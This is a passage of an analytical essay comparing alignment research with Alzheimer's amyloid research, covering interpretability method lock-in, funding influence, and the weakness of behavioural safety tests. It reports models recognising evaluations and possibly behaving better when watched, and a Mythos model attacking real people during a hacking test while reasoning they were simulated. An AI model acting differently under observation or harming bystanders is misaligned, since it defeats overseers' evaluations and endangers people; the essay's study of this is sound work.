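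Correcting the premise took much longer. More than six years passed between the 2020 circuit and Cammarata's essay, and he may still be wrong. Some researchers had kept studying neurons throughout. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in January that neurons described a model as compactly as autoencoders did, but it was the essay, by a well-known insider, that became widely read. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced that the site had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. A shared platform that can change this fast makes lock-in to one method less likely, but it could also help the next fashionable method spread before anyone has tested it properly.

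Autoencoders are one tool within interpretability, and after cutting back on them, DeepMind's team planned other work on the insides of models. Drug companies similarly moved from one antibody to another while continuing to target amyloid. The episode is therefore much weaker evidence that the field would give up interpretability itself if it stopped being useful.

### Mentors, reviewers and dissent

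In alignment, a few dozen mentors and grantmakers partly resemble the amyloid supporters on grant panels, because they influence what newcomers work on. Kantamneni's study came from a group mentored by Nanda, whose influence helped expose a weakness in autoencoders, a popular method. A mentor who still believed in autoencoders could have steered the same people into improving them.

There is little evidence that such people have shut out rival agendas, but this is only mildly reassuring. Nobody has published the equivalent of Itzhaki's reviews or interviewed two dozen alignment researchers about ideas they could not get funded, and private funders explain few of their rejections.

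In October 2026, in the best-known recent conflict over dissent, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, while they accused it of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The three feared that the affair had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". On either account, the dispute was about disclosure, not which research agenda to pursue. It could still make employees more cautious in general, including about criticising a favoured agenda.

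### Tests that a model may recognise

In alignment, behavioral test results are a clear counterpart to plaque as a surrogate measure. A company wants to know how a model will behave when real people rely on it, so it puts the model in staged situations and counts how often it deceives someone or exceeds its instructions. The company uses the results to help decide whether the model is safe to release.

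The model may notice that the situation is staged. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of them. Plaque has many faults as a surrogate, but the amount of plaque doesn't depend on whether a patient is about to be scanned.

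A model that suspects it is being tested may behave the same way anyway, so the important measure is how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for saying little about this. Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did little to estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

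Researchers can investigate this directly. Alexander describes how Anthropic suppressed the internal signal for being in a test in an earlier Mythos model. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. But nobody knows how much of the model's awareness of being tested the researchers removed, so the true effect could be larger.

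It is also easy to excuse a model's bad behaviour because it thought it was being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

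OpenAI did take bad results seriously in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short on safety. It had been due in October and could do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI could have blamed the tests, but it gave up a valuable release because of a surrogate measure.

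This is a counterexample to the idea that companies always explain failures away. It does not show that the tests are good enough, because failing one is more informative than passing it. Evaluators have good reason to worry if a model misbehaves even when it may suspect it is being tested, but a model that passes may be well aligned or may only have recognised the test. The same doubt applies to any test passed by GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released in November.

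### Has the field drifted towards easier problems?

Some critics think alignment research is already stuck on easier problems, a broader kind of lock-in than reliance on one tool. In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works mainly on theory, compared the field to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that people who try the hardest problems get few results, so many quit or switch to easier ones. Those who choose easier problems publish results, win grants and train the next group of newcomers. This can happen without anyone suppressing the harder work. Robakis saw the same thing happen to junior scientists in Alzheimer's research.

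Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long criticised the field's strategy, argues that researchers prefer to work on dangers that company leaders and politicians can easily understand. Company leaders would probably insist on solving these problems before releasing a model anyway. They might overlook more obscure problems, such as how an AI should reason about unsettled philosophical questions, and few people work on those.

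Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, is harsher. He says most alignment research no longer tries to develop the new concepts that scientific progress depends on. He also says the community set out to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities but has mostly done the opposite, while some of its members gained a lot of power.

DeepMind's experiment suggests one answer to Wentworth. The team chose to work on detecting harmful requests partly because it is an easy, measurable problem. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a method that will eventually help with ambitious goals should let researchers do something new today. The test exposed a weakness that more ambitious work on autoencoders had missed. Without such tests, a theorist can spend years on a mistaken idea and never find out. This answer works less well against Dai, because there is no convenient test for a problem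 that nobody can yet state clearly.

Others replied to Ngo that AI's abilities were easier to improve than its alignment, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to attract people who wanted to build it first. If so, a wiser community might have done little better. Ngo wants more work on agent foundations, one of the smallest agendas. One critic objected that intelligence may be too messy for theories like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. They could have, but his examples don't show how to tell in advance which messy subjects have a simple underlying theory.

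Dai agrees with Ngo that something went wrong, but doubts that the theorists were wiser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main center for agent foundations research, once planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Dai thinks that extra money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Ngo questions whether that was still the plan by then, and argues that failure would have done little harm because the first step was theory.

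The critics' account of why people change topics is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the impressions of experienced insiders. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers left theory because they could not get funding and how many because they stopped believing in it. Dai's point about MIRI also applies to Alzheimer's disease, where antivirals were neglected for decades and then failed their first trial. A field can underfund an idea even if the idea turns out to be wrong.

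### Faster experiments, but no patients

Alignment's biggest advantage over Alzheimer's research is speed. The A4 trial treated volunteers for about four and a half years before showing that solanezumab did not help them. Anyone with modest computing power can repeat much of the work in alignment on open models, and a pseudonymous researcher extended Goodfire's test to 23 of them in less than three weeks. Alignment researchers also argue in public. Marks and Nanda's exchange appeared in the comments below DeepMind's results, while Alzheimer's researchers who could not find Aβ\*56 mostly told one another at conferences.

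These advantages apply mainly to claims that researchers can test on today's models. Alzheimer's researchers eventually had to measure whether patients kept their memories, which showed that removing plaque helped only a little. Alignment researchers cannot run an equivalent test on the systems that worry them most, because those systems do not exist yet. They can measure whether a probe detects harmful requests. But a method could do well on every current test and still fail on a more capable model, and no trial would have revealed the problem in time.

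Commercial interests are also harder to separate from the research in AI alignment than in Alzheimer's. Drug companies wanted amyloid to be the right target, but they had to persuade regulators and insurers. An AI company designs many of its own alignment tests, runs them on its own model and largely decides what counts as a pass. It also has more reason to pay for research that makes its next product easier to release than for research that might show the product should not be released.

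Amyloid researchers had three decades to fail, improve their trials and produce two modestly effective drugs. Alignment researchers may have far less time. If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers worked from a misreading of one circuit for six years, and AI has changed so much in that time that another six-year mistake could now be found too late to correct.
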